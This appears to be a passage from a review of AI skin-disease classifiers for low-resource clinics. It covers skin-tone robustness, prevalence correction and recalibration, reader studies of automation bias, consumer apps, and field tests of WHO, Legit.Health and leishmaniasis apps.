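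Even the skin around a growth can mislead a diagnostic program. Attia and Mukherjee cut 150 growths out of their images and placed each on artificial skin in six different tones. A classifier trained on ordinary images changed its answer on whether the growth was melanoma in 19.8% of these pictures, although the growth was the same. After they retrained the classifier on images with repainted backgrounds, so that skin tone was no longer correlated with diagnosis, the figure fell to 5.4%. Random backgrounds that did not look like skin worked about as well as realistic skin tones.

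This made the classifier steadier but hardly more accurate for dark-skinned patients. It got 66% of 100 real images of dark skin right, up from 64% before the change. A plain classifier trained on 6,998 images rather than 1,548 got 82% of the same images right. These figures are rough because the test used so few images, but they suggest that editing can't replace a larger collection of images.

Software can also check a photograph before the patient leaves. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes an app used at a public university hospital in north-eastern Brazil. The app checks for blur, bad exposure and compression faults, and prompts the user to retake the photograph if it finds any. It also crops the image around the lesion, which removes much of the background. When the team used the same quality checks to filter a public training collection, average accuracy on the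 hospital's photographs rose from 49.8% to 52.0%. That gain is small, and a retake probably helps the individual patient more than the filter helps the program.

### Correcting the scores for a new disease mix

The easiest remedy requires an estimate of how common each disease is at the clinic, but no new photographs. A well-calibrated classifier's score for a disease combines how well the photograph fits the disease with how common the disease was in the training data. If a clinic sees a different mix of diseases, it can replace the training frequencies with its own.

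Let $P(x \mid d)$ be the probability that a patient with disease $d$ produces photograph $x$, and let $\pi_d$ be the disease's frequency in the training set. By Bayes' rule, the score should be

$$p_d = \frac{P(x \mid d)\,\pi_d}{\sum_j P(x \mid j)\,\pi_j}$$

In a clinic where the frequencies are $\pi'_d$, the same formula holds with $\pi'$ in place of $\pi$. The first formula shows that $P(x \mid d)$ is proportional to $p_d/\pi_d$. Putting this into the second gives the corrected score:

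$$p'_d = \frac{p_d\,\pi'_d/\pi_d}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

The correction multiplies each disease's score by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose that a program gives a rash 60% for eczema and 40% for tinea (ringworm). In its training set, eczema was three times as common as tinea. In the clinic, tinea is three times as common as eczema. If these are the only two diseases, eczema's frequency has gone from 75% to 25% and tinea's from 25% to 75%:

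| | Score | New ÷ old frequency | Product | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 60% | 1/3 | 0.20 | 14% |
| Tinea | 40% | 3 | 1.20 | 86% |

The photograph is the same, but tinea is now the more likely diagnosis. A change this large is realistic, given how much the ratio of eczema to fungal infection differed between the village surveys in Laos and Cameroon.

The correction adjusts only for differences in how common each disease is, and assumes that each disease looks the same in both places. This assumption is often false. Eczema can look different in African patients, and steroid cream can change how ringworm looks. If patients come to the clinic later, their disease will also look more advanced.

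The scores must also be well calibrated before they are adjusted. A program that wrongly gives eczema 99% and tinea 1% will still give eczema 92% after the same correction. The correction cannot add a disease that was missing from training, because that disease has no score to adjust. The old frequencies must be those in the training set. Developers need to publish these, because they may differ from the frequencies in the country that supplied the photographs. The new frequencies often come from clinic registers, which contain the staff's own mistakes.

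The correction can push a rare but dangerous disease off the shortlist. If leprosy made up 10% of the training photographs but affects 0.2% of the clinic's patients, the correction lowers a score of 50% to about 1.8%. Even if that probability is right, it is high enough to justify a one-minute test for loss of feeling. A clinic should therefore compare the corrected score for leprosy with the threshold for that test, even when several harmless diseases rank above it.

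### Recalibration and training on local cases

If a clinic has some diagnosed cases, it can recalibrate the program by comparing its scores with those diagnoses. The simplest method divides every raw score by the same number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax formula. In the earlier example with raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a temperature of 2 lowers eczema's share from 64% to 46%. This method can make the program less overconfident, but it can't improve its top-3 accuracy because the order of the diseases stays the same.

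Rikhye and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each category of disease, which can change the order. For instance, dividing eczema's score of 2 by 4 and leaving ringworm's score of 1 alone puts ringworm first. They fitted the temperatures on a fifth of the Stanford cases and tested them on the rest. They also tried several kinds of retraining, and the preprint gives the top-3 accuracy for each:

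| Change to the program | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibration only | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retraining on the old cases, resampled to Stanford's disease mix, with recalibration | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retraining with a random fifth of Stanford's cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retraining with Stanford cases added, mostly of unfamiliar diseases | 83.7% | 80.2% |
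| Fine-tuning the last layer with such cases, with recalibration | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Recalibration without retraining gained 4 to 8 points. Retraining on resampled old cases, without Stanford photographs, added little more. The largest gains came from retraining on Stanford cases of diseases that had been rare in the original training set. Randomly selected Stanford cases helped much less, presumably because most of them showed diseases the program already handled well. A clinic that can afford expert diagnoses for only a few hundred photographs should therefore choose mainly photographs of diseases that were rare in the program's training set.

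Fine-tuning only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network and takes far less computing. Accuracy also improved for darker-skinned patients, although the investigators had chosen the new cases mainly by disease. On clinicians' photographs, accuracy for skin types V and VI rose from 62% to 81%, but this result again comes from only about 50 people. On patients' photographs, the best version was still less accurate than Stanford's dermatologists, who scored 86.8%.

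Bezerra and colleagues found a larger benefit from local photographs in Brazil. They trained five networks, and two combinations of them, on a public collection of smartphone photographs from another Brazilian university. Average accuracy was 74.6% on that collection, 49.8% at their own hospital and 16.7% on DDI. All three tests used the same six kinds of growth, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. Differences in how common each disease was could explain part of these falls. The rest must come from the patients or the photographs, not from unfamiliar diseases, because every disease in the tests was also in the training set.

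When the team trained the same networks on their own hospital's photographs, average accuracy there was 80.4%. That figure may be too high, because the collection has 3,401 images of only 200 lesions and the paper does not report whether images of the same lesion were used in both training and testing. Tests on photographs from elsewhere avoid this problem, and accuracy on DDI rose from 16.7% to 41.5%. Training on the hospital's photographs together with the filtered public ones did better still, reaching 57.0% on DDI and 85.1% on each of the other two collections. Local photographs seem to work best when added to a larger collection.

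### How few local photographs are enough

Kunwor and colleagues suggest that a clinic may need very few labelled photographs. They repeated their SCIN test with ten for each of the seven categories. DermLIP scored 0.41 and MONET scored 0.39, slightly better than their scores of 0.36 and 0.34 with the full training set. The cancer-trained network scored only 0.19. Ten examples per category can help only a network whose features already separate the diseases. A clinic should therefore start from a broad dermatology model, even if a cancer classifier has a better published score.

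The claim that ten examples recover "most attainable performance" is less encouraging than it sounds. More labels should not make a classifier worse, so the full training was probably not well tuned, and 0.36 is probably not the best score DermLIP's features allow. The categories were also very broad, and a nurse who knows only that a rash is "infectious" cannot decide whether to give an antifungal cream or treat the household for scabies.

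Identifying a particular disease takes more photographs. With 16 West African photographs per disease, Wang and colleagues' classifier still scored far lower than it did with the full training set. Ten photographs per disease are enough to begin adapting a program, but a clinic will probably need many more.

### Artificial photographs of dark skin

Since real photographs of dark skin are scarce, some developers generate artificial ones. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator on labelled skin photographs from the United States and unlabelled ones from Australia and Colombia, then added its pictures to a classifier's training set. In one experiment, where one sex had very few training photographs, this raised sensitivity for three skin cancers by 63.5% over the baseline on Australian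 patients and narrowed the gap between the sexes. This shows that artificial pictures can help a program in a new place, but not that they would narrow a gap between skin colours.

To address skin colour directly, Shabu and colleagues trained an image generator on the 1,407 images that ITA had labelled as type V or VI, then added 808 generated images to the archive. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 92.1%. However, the 92.1% was measured on test images that included artificial ones, which may have been easier, and the AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. They reported no results by skin tone, and no dermatologist checked the pictures. The program's task was also to separate growths of pigment cells from other growths, which groups harmless moles with melanoma. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the program became safer for dark-skinned patients.

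Attia and Mukherjee object to the whole approach of using artificial pictures to make up for a lack of real photographs of dark skin. A generator needs those same photographs to learn what a disease looks like on dark skin. It may also blur or recolour the features that distinguish one disease from another while keeping the old label. These objections are strongest for rare diseases such as leprosy, where a generator would have few examples in any skin colour. A developer's claim that artificial pictures helped needs to be tested on real photographs of dark-skinned patients, with their skin types recorded by someone who examined them.

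## Experiments on people who diagnose with the software's help

Investigators study how a program's suggestions affect people's diagnoses by having them diagnose cases with and without the suggestions and comparing the answers. Few have done this for skin disease. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024), a review of studies in primary care, found that only four of 15 made this comparison. Most participants in such experiments have worked from stored images, with no patient present.

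### How much doctors and nurses gain

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, an early experiment on skin growths, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people, mostly dermatologists and trainees, to sort dermoscopic images into seven categories. They classified each image alone and then again after seeing the program's output. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the output was a percentage for each category.

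*Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Way, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested a Google tool with 20 American primary care doctors and 20 nurse practitioners who work without a doctor's supervision, a group more like the staff of a rural clinic. Each reviewed 1,048 teledermatology cases covering 120 conditions, alternating between batches with and without the tool. With the tool, the nurse practitioners' agreement with a panel of dermatologists rose from 46% to 58%, and the doctors' from 48% to 58%.

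Groh, Badri and colleagues recruited doctors from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024). Each doctor typed up to three diagnoses for a single photograph, saw one suggestion from a program and could then revise the list. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reported a test in which 41 clinicians diagnosed growths with help from PanDerm.

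The table shows how often people's first answer was right in these four experiments.

| People | Alone | With help | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 readers, mostly dermatologists and trainees | 64% | 77% | 78% |
| 20 primary care doctors | 48% | 58% | 63% |
| 20 nurse practitioners | 46% | 58% | 63% |
| 296 dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| 350 primary care doctors | 13% | 22% | 47% |
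| 41 clinicians with PanDerm | 69% | 80% | 81% |

Every group improved, but none did better than the program alone. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, credits Tschandl and colleagues with showing that people and software together beat either alone. That is true of the study's pooled answers, which combined many readers' diagnoses with the program's and reached 81.0% accuracy, but a clinic with one nurse has no group of readers to pool.

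Doctors also left many correct suggestions unused. Groh and colleagues gave some doctors an artificially improved program that was right 84% of the time. Primary care doctors using it did better than unaided dermatologists, but only about 31% of their first answers were right. Many doctors had put the program's suggestion lower on their list of possible diagnoses. The share of primary care doctors' lists that included the right diagnosis rose from 17% to 47% even with the ordinary program.

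Three recent Spanish studies tested Legit.Health, a commercial device that shows five diagnoses with a confidence value for each. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists two of the studies in its catalogue. In one, NCT07428954, ten primary care doctors and six dermatologists judged 29 images. EMA's *Non-invasive prospective Pilot in a Live Environment* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with the device from 62.9% to 89.9% among the primary care doctors and from 76.5% to 86.9% among the dermatologists. In the other, NCT07428941, nine primary care doctors judged 30 images. EMA's *Non-Invasive Prospective Pilot in a Live Environment* (2025) reports that their accuracy rose from 73.0% to 82.2%, with no gain for basal cell carcinoma.

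These two results are weak evidence of how the device would perform in a clinic. The company sponsored both trials and registered them with ClinicalTrials.gov more than a year after they ended. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial records, the images in the larger trial came from public atlases and the company's own databases, so the device may have had an easier task than usual. The company also hoped the device would reduce referrals, but the catalogue entries can't show a reduction because they give the share of cases that doctors would not refer after seeing the device's answers and not the share before.

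### Right answers that become wrong

A tool can raise average accuracy while also causing many new mistakes. If it raises the number of correct diagnoses from 48 to 58 in 100, it may have corrected ten mistakes and caused none, or corrected 25 and caused 15. Way and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because each clinician saw each patient only once, either with help or without it. Experiments can distinguish them by recording each clinician's answer before and after the tool's suggestion.

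The third Spanish study, *Enhanced Diagnosis of Generalized Pustular Psoriasis With the Legit.Health Device* (Medela, Hernández Montilla and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 clinicians 100 images with patient histories. The images showed 15 similar-looking conditions, including generalized pustular psoriasis, a rare and dangerous form of psoriasis that doctors often mistake for an infection. The table shows the counts of the clinicians' answers.

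| Answer before and after the device's help | Primary care doctors | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 199 | 37 |
| Right, then wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Right both times | 431 | 221 |
| Wrong both times | 366 | 131 |

With the device, doctors corrected about ten wrong answers for each right one they gave up. Primary care doctors corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up 4.2% of their right ones, while dermatologists corrected 22% and gave up 1.8%. The primary care doctors therefore gained more. They may also have lost more, but they gave up only 19 right answers and the dermatologists four, which is too few to be sure. A clinic would probably get a worse ratio than ten to one, because the company had trained the device further on images of the rare psoriasis before the test and had screened every test image for quality. Some of the paper's authors work for the company,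 and others work for the drug company that supplied the psoriasis images.

Groh and colleagues found little damage from wrong suggestions. When the program was wrong, the accuracy of first answers fell by 1.2 percentage points among both dermatologists and primary care doctors, which could be due to chance. But primary care doctors' first answers were right for only about 13 of every 100 photographs, so a fall of 1.2 points could be almost a tenth of their right answers. When none of their own three diagnoses was right, primary care doctors moved the program's wrong suggestion to the top in 14% of cases and dermatologists in 10%. Swapping one wrong diagnosis for another leaves accuracy unchanged, but the patient may get a more harmful treatment.

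In a second experiment with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice by altering some of the program's percentages to favour a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. Accuracy typically rose by 9.5% with the unaltered output and fell by 6.3% with the altered output, which misled people at every level of experience. A real program's mistakes could be harder to spot than these, because programs, like nurses, tend to confuse diseases that look alike.

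### Automation bias and training

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgment or other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. For example, a health worker might drop a correct suspicion of leprosy because the program lists eczema, or skip the test for loss of feeling after the program names a harmless disease.

The clearest measurements come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate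 the harm of wrong suggestions because the baseline is right suggestions rather than no suggestions.

Two other experiments did compare people's answers with and without help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray reading, correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, about the same as for participants overall. Incorrect feedback lowered their accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 for participants overall. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans normal without the software, but seven when it raised false alarms. Very experienced readers called 19 normal in both cases.

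In skin disease, the evidence is fairly consistent that beginners gain most. With PanDerm, the least competent clinicians gained 17%, the middle group 12% and the most competent 6%. Evidence that beginners also lose most is more limited and comes largely from these radiology experiments.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Two nurses each see 100 patients, and the program is right for 60% of patients, whether or not the nurse is right.

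| | New nurse | Experienced nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 30 | 70 |
| Nurse wrong, program right | 42 | 18 |
| Mistakes corrected by accepting the program's answer | 35 | 12 |
| Nurse right, program wrong | 12 | 28 |
| Right answers lost by accepting the program's answer | 10 | 7 |
| Right with the program's help | 55 | 75 |

The new nurse ends with 25 more correct diagnoses and the experienced nurse with five more. The new nurse starts with more mistakes for the program to correct, but can't tell good suggestions from bad and accepts five-sixths of both kinds. As a result, the new nurse loses a third of the diagnoses that were right, while the experienced nurse loses a tenth. If both accepted every suggestion, both would end with 60 correct diagnoses, a large gain for the new nurse and a loss for the experienced one.

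Whether the new nurse's patients are better off depends on which diagnoses changed. Suppose that each of the 35 corrections spares a patient one unit of harm, such as a few more weeks of itching. Of the ten spoiled diagnoses, eight cause one unit of harm each, but two are in patients with leprosy and cause 20 units each. The corrections prevent 35 units of harm and the spoiled diagnoses cause 48, so the patients as a group are worse off even though accuracy has almost doubled. An experiment should therefore report spoiled diagnoses separately for each dangerous disease.

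The example also suggests that a nurse who knows leprosy well but lacks confidence may lose more than a complete beginner, who has few right answers to give up. Tschandl and colleagues found that people changed 37.5% of their diagnoses when they were unsure and 14.7% when they were confident. Confident experts gained nothing from the program, so they could safely have ignored it. The least experienced people often deferred to it even when they felt confident.

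### Light and dark skin

The software's help can also widen gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups of patients. Without suggestions, Groh and colleagues' participants were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on light skin (types I to IV). The program was about equally accurate on both, but its suggestions widened the primary care doctors' gap by another five points because their accuracy improved less on dark skin than on light. The dermatologists' gap did not clearly change.

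A plausible explanation from Groh and colleagues is that a suggestion prompts doctors to consider a disease, but generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Primary care doctors who saw mostly white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. A nurse in Ghana or Kenya sees dark skin every day, so inexperience with it may be less of a problem there.

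In Google's experiment, the accuracy gap between racial and ethnic groups widened only slightly when clinicians had the software's help. Way, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*, compared the results by patients' self-reported race or ethnicity. Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points in every group. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy grew from 5.3 to 6.6 points for doctors and from 5.2 to 6.0 for nurse practitioners. Diagnoses were most accurate on average for Black patients, with or without help.

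The two results are compatible. Race is a poor measure of skin colour, and Google's cases included a medical history, which doesn't depend on how the skin looks. Groh and colleagues also chose their eight main diseases partly because dermatologists expected doctors to diagnose them less accurately on some skin tones, so their result is closer to a worst case than to an average across all skin disease.

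### Patients who use an app alone

*Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google experiment with 2,345 members of the public. JAMA Dermatology published the experiment as *Consumer Understanding of Skin Concerns With an AI-Powered Informational Tool*. According to ReachMD's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), the participants were Americans who had looked for information about a skin problem in the past year.

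Participants saw photographs and histories from a teledermatology service and imagined having the condition. The investigators randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group used ordinary tools such as web searches. Another used a prototype app that showed three to seven possible conditions on cards, with textbook pictures and advice. The third used a simulated app whose cards showed the diagnoses from a panel of dermatologists.

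With the app, 22.8% of answers named the condition correctly, compared with 7.9% with ordinary tools and 36.2% with the simulated app. Participants could also decline to name a condition. Subtracting the correct answers from the share who gave a name shows how many gave a wrong one:

| Answer | Ordinary tools | App | Simulated app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| Wrong name | 33% | 39% | 26% |
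| No name | 59% | 38% | 38% |

With the app, people named the right condition nearly three times as often, but they also gave more wrong names because they were more willing to name something. Those who saw the cards were also more confident in their answers, and a patient who is confident in a wrong answer may stop seeking help. Even when people saw the dermatologists' own diagnoses on the screen, almost two-thirds of their answers were wrong or missing, so a more accurate classifier would solve only part of the problem.

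Knowing the name of a condition did little to help people decide what to do. They chose a suitable next step, such as home treatment or an urgent appointment, in 60% of cases with ordinary tools and 63.5% with the simulated app. The real app brought no clear improvement. People using it chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would in 30% of cases, compared with 27% in the group with ordinary tools. If that difference is real, about 30 more patients in every 1,000 would wait too long. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), Sayres suggested that future apps may need to guide users on severity and urgency rather than just give them more information.

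People may think harder about their own skin than about a stranger's. In *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI* (2025), 110 people in California used an app for their own skin problems and then saw a clinician. The app more than tripled the number who could name their condition, but most still could not. Participants relied heavily on finding an example picture that looked like their own skin, so an app that showed only light skin could mislead a dark-skinned patient even if its classifier were equally accurate on light and dark skin.

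### Ways to show the answer

Tschandl and colleagues compared several ways of displaying the same program's output. Percentages for all seven diagnoses helped users, but a single percentage for the chance of cancer did not help them choose among the seven. Similar images with known diagnoses did not help either. The program showed the four closest images for each of the seven diagnoses, and users had to work out the answer from all 28. This took about 16 seconds, compared with five for the percentages, and users looked at fewer of the images as the test went on. Images may still help when they accompany a short list of names, as they did in Google's app.

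Showing the program's confidence might help users decide when to doubt it, but the evidence conflicts. Tschandl and colleagues found that people switched diagnosis more often when the program gave its first choice a much higher percentage than it gave their own diagnosis. Medela and colleagues found that clinicians switched about equally often whatever confidence the device displayed. That finding is uncertain because 69 of the 100 images fell in the highest confidence band and only 14 had a confidence below 60%.

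The order of the buttons on the screen also affects accuracy. Groh and colleagues let doctors put the program's suggestion first, add it to their list, or ignore it. For half of the doctors, they reversed the buttons so that "put it first" was at the bottom. These doctors chose that option nine percentage points less often, and the diagnosis they finally ranked first was correct less often, by 12 points among dermatologists and seven among primary care doctors. Accuracy fell because the program was much more accurate than most users and the reversed order discouraged them from following it. In a clinic where the program is less accurate than the nurse, the same design would protect patients.

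Many of these experiments asked people to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the program's. This makes them think about the case first and leaves a record of every answer they change. This approach can also catch errors after a real consultation. Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 doctors cases they had previously managed in person, without telling them so, along with the program's percentages. Correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%, and the doctors decided to monitor seven of 45 harmless growths that they had originally cut out. Way and colleagues' participants did about as well with the tool as primary care doctors in some of the other experiments. But none of these skin experiments directly compared committing first with seeing the program's diagnosis first, so it is unclear how much committing first protects against automation bias.

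*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after investigators told them the system was unreliable. It also describes a pathology tool that improved average accuracy but misled people on hard cases, where they most needed help.

### From online readers to a nurse with 100 patients a day

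A nurse who sees 100 patients in eight hours has less than five minutes for each. If 6–24% of visits are for skin complaints, as in the primary care figures cited earlier, the nurse sees six to 24 skin patients a day. Google's tool added only five to seven seconds to a typical review, but its users already had the photographs. If taking and sending a photograph took two minutes, 24 patients would take 48 minutes. A busy nurse might use the program only for puzzling cases, or accept its first answer without examining the patient. The online experiments didn't test either response to a long queue.

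Some differences between the experiments and clinical practice make the results look too pessimistic. Most participants could not examine the patient, so their unaided accuracy was probably lower than it would be in person. The doctors in Groh and colleagues' experiment had just one photograph and no history. A nurse who examines patients may be more accurate without the software and have better grounds for rejecting its wrong suggestions.

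Other differences make the experiments' results look too favourable. The program will probably be wrong more often in an unfamiliar clinic, so it could mislead users more often. Groh and colleagues also told doctors the right diagnosis after every photograph, so the doctors could learn when to distrust the program, whereas a rural nurse may never find out whether a diagnosis was right. Nurses with little training in skin disease may also defer to the program more readily than the doctors in these experiments did, as some health workers in Kenya report doing.

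The nurse practitioners in Google's experiment are probably the closest stand-ins for rural nurses, but they had 13 years of experience on average and worked in a country with many dermatologists. Their gain of 12 points is a reason to test a tool with rural nurses, who may gain a different amount. With the tool, the nurse practitioners and doctors wanted to refer about 3% fewer cases. This would save needless journeys if the patients no longer referred were safe to treat locally, but it would be dangerous if they included people with leprosy or melanoma.

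Experiments can also take place during real consultations. Syfrah lists a trial in El Salvador in which primary care doctors see patients by telemedicine with an AI assistant switched on or off, and researchers compare how often the doctors' diagnoses are right with and without it. The trial covers general medicine rather than skin disease, but the same design would work for a skin classifier.

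## Field tests in clinics with few dermatologists

In a field test, investigators try the software on patients who come to a clinic, using the clinic's own staff, lighting and internet connection. They can measure how often the software is right, how often health workers are right when they use it, or how soon patients get better. In most published field tests, they have measured only the software's accuracy. In a few, they have assessed the workers' diagnoses, usually without checking how accurate the same workers were without the software.

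### The WHO app in Kenya

The AI version of WHO's Skin NTDs app had its first field test in Kenya in 2024. Kenya's Ministry of Health chose five counties where skin NTDs occur: Baringo, Nakuru, West Pokot, Kwale and Kajiado. Quilter and colleagues report that the research team invited 50 randomly selected health workers, none of them dermatologists, from facilities that ranged from nurse-led clinics to referral hospitals. Of these, 47 came to a workshop in April and practised photographing each other. The classifiers need an internet connection, so the project gave each worker just under $40 for mobile data. It also ran a WhatsApp group for technical help, but clinics that adopt the app later may have neither the data allowance nor the technical help.

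Under the plan reported by Medical Xpress (2024), the workers would diagnose each patient themselves and use the app at the same time. Two dermatologists, one in Tunisia and one in Kenya, would then diagnose the case without seeing the app's result. The test was meant to last two months, but it ran from June to October and used three dermatologists.

Carrion, Fuster Casanovas and colleagues reported the results in a 2025 conference abstract in the *European Journal of Public Health*. Forty workers uploaded 605 photographs, and the three dermatologists' consensus served as the reference diagnosis. The skin NTD classifier was 78% accurate and did better on the diseases endemic in Kenya. The classifier for common conditions was 80% accurate.

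These are good figures for photographs that ordinary health workers took of their own patients, and far better than the 17% that an older commercial program scored on Ugandan photographs. But they are hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't define accuracy. The app lists several possible diseases for each photograph, and 80% would be much less impressive if the correct disease could be anywhere on the list than if it had to be the first answer.

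It is also unclear which photographs the 78% refers to. The NTD classifier can identify only tropical diseases, so if most of the 605 patients had common conditions, as patients in such clinics usually do, the 78% probably covers only the photographs that showed a skin NTD. There may have been 300 of these, which would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, or 50, which would give about 11.

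The biggest gap is that the abstract gives no sensitivity for any single disease. These invented counts show how much an overall figure of 78% could hide:

| Disease | Photographs | Right answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scabies | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Tungiasis | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Leprosy | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78% |

The overall figure does not show that this program would suit a ministry that wants to treat scabies but not one that mainly wants to find leprosy.

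Other accounts of the test describe the result differently. A second abstract, *OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care* (Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues, 2025), limits the 80% to diseases for which the developers had more training photographs. José Antonio Ruiz-Postigo, the WHO medical officer who works on the app, called the 80% a sensitivity in an interview with WHO Foundation. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for skin-related neglected tropical diseases (skin NTDs)* (Yotsu, Oiwoh and colleagues, 2025) also reports the 80% as a sensitivity, and gives counts of patients where the abstracts give counts of photographs.

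| Account | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carrion and colleagues, first abstract | 605 photographs | Accuracy of 78% for skin NTDs and 80% for common conditions |
| Carrion and colleagues, second abstract | 605 photographs | Accuracy of 80% in diseases with more training photographs |
| WHO Foundation | Not given | Sensitivity of around 80% |
| Yotsu and colleagues | 605 patients | Sensitivity of about 80% |

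If the 80% leaves out diseases with few training photographs, it leaves out the ones on which the app is likely to do worst. If some patients contributed several photographs, there were fewer than 605 patients and the result is less certain. A full paper would settle these points, but none appears to have followed the abstracts. When Quilter and colleagues published their interviews with the Kenyan workers in July 2026, they cited the paper by Pons and colleagues for the algorithm's performance, which reports the developers' internal tests.

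The workers may also have chosen which patients to photograph. Forty workers uploaded 605 photographs in five months, or about three a month each. A worker who saw one skin patient every working day would have seen about 100 in that time and photographed about 15. Workers might have picked puzzling cases, which would lower the app's score, or striking ones that looked like the pictures in their training, which would raise it. Neither abstract reports how many skin patients the workers saw.

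Ruiz-Postigo called 80% excellent because a family doctor without training in dermatology gets 20–40% of cases right. That comparison uses different doctors and different patients. The Kenyan workers were supposed to record their own diagnoses, so the team may have the data for a much better comparison, but neither abstract gives the workers' accuracy. The first abstract still concludes that the app "enhances diagnostic accuracy", which its data can't show. Its statement that the app reduced referrals is based on interviews and group discussions with workers, and neither abstract gives a count.

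### The same app in a Senegalese hospital

A study in Senegal should fill some of these gaps. Sall and colleagues planned to photograph about 800 skin lesions at the regional hospital in Thiès, 70 km from Dakar. The hospital's three dermatologists see around 350 patients a week. A medically trained researcher takes the photographs. A dermatologist makes the reference diagnosis by examining the patient in person, which is better than judging from a photograph, but there is no second opinion.

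The protocol defines a right answer more clearly than the Kenyan abstracts do, with separate results for the app's first answer, its first three and its first five. The main analysis will test whether the broad screener can distinguish skin NTDs from everything else, so it will measure specificity, which the test on leprosy photographs by Deps and colleagues could not. The team will also photograph healthy skin to see how often the app wrongly reports disease.

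The study will provide less evidence on individual tropical diseases. If skin NTDs are as common in Thiès as in the Ethiopian and Tanzanian clinics described earlier, where they made up 5.9% of diagnoses, 800 photographs would include about 47 of them. That is enough to estimate sensitivity for skin NTDs as a group to within about 11 percentage points, but the study covers 12 diseases and may include only a handful of patients with leprosy. The team also excludes lesions on the face and fingers to protect patients' identity. Scabies is often most visible between the fingers, so the study will miss some of the most typical cases.

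The app's task is also easier in a hospital dermatology department than in a village clinic, because the photographer is trained and nurses will not have referred patients whose disease they failed to notice. A poor result in Thiès would be a strong reason not to rely on the app in villages, but a good result would still need to be checked in village clinics. Data collection began in August 2024, and the team expected first results in 2025. No accuracy results appear to have been published so far.

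### Two leishmaniasis apps in South America

The Brazilian test of a leishmaniasis app has the most complete published counts of any field test described here. Okita and colleagues gave seven phones to staff at two specialist centres in the Amazon between November 2024 and January 2025. The app works offline. It prompts the user to retake blurred pictures, separates the sore from the surrounding skin, and then reports only whether the sore appears to be leishmaniasis. Specialists made the final diagnosis from the patient's history and, where needed, laboratory tests, which is a stronger reference than a panel looking at photographs.

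The app caught 85 of 92 leishmaniasis sores but also wrongly flagged 74 of the 114 other sores. Diseases missing from the training photographs explain only part of this. The app wrongly flagged 48 of the 69 sores caused by such diseases (70%), but also 26 of the 45 whose cause had been in training (58%). Before the app reached a clinic, its specificity in the developers' own test was already only 49%.

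A flag from the app only slightly raised the chance that a sore was leishmaniasis, from 45% among all sores in these centres to 53% among flagged ones. A clear result was more informative, since only 15% of cleared sores were leishmaniasis. If a village health worker used the app where 5% of suspicious sores are leishmaniasis, and it was as accurate there, it would flag 66% of patients, and 7% of those would have the disease. About 1% of cleared patients would have it. The app might help the worker decide whom not to send on a long journey, but referring every flagged patient would still mean sending about two-thirds of them all.

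The specificity may be somewhat better in practice. After removing duplicates and poor pictures, Okita and colleagues had 351 lesions, but they excluded 145 that had no final diagnosis. If specialists did not pursue a diagnosis for sores that were obviously not leishmaniasis, this exclusion removed many easy cases. Of the seven users who gave their views, three said the app helped moderately with sorting and referring patients, three said it helped slightly, and one said it did not help.

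Health workers can also look for leishmaniasis without image analysis. *Diagnosing skin neglected tropical diseases with the aid of digital health tools*, a 2024 scoping review, describes a test of the Guaral app around Tumaco, Colombia. Community health workers used the app to apply a clinical prediction rule, a set of findings that together suggest the disease, and referred suspected cases to a remote doctor. Among 122 patients, the app identified more than 95% of true cases. The review doesn't report specificity, so Guaral may raise as many false alarms as the Brazilian app. Still, if a short checklist can achieve the same high sensitivity as image AI, sensitivity alone doesn't justify using image AI.

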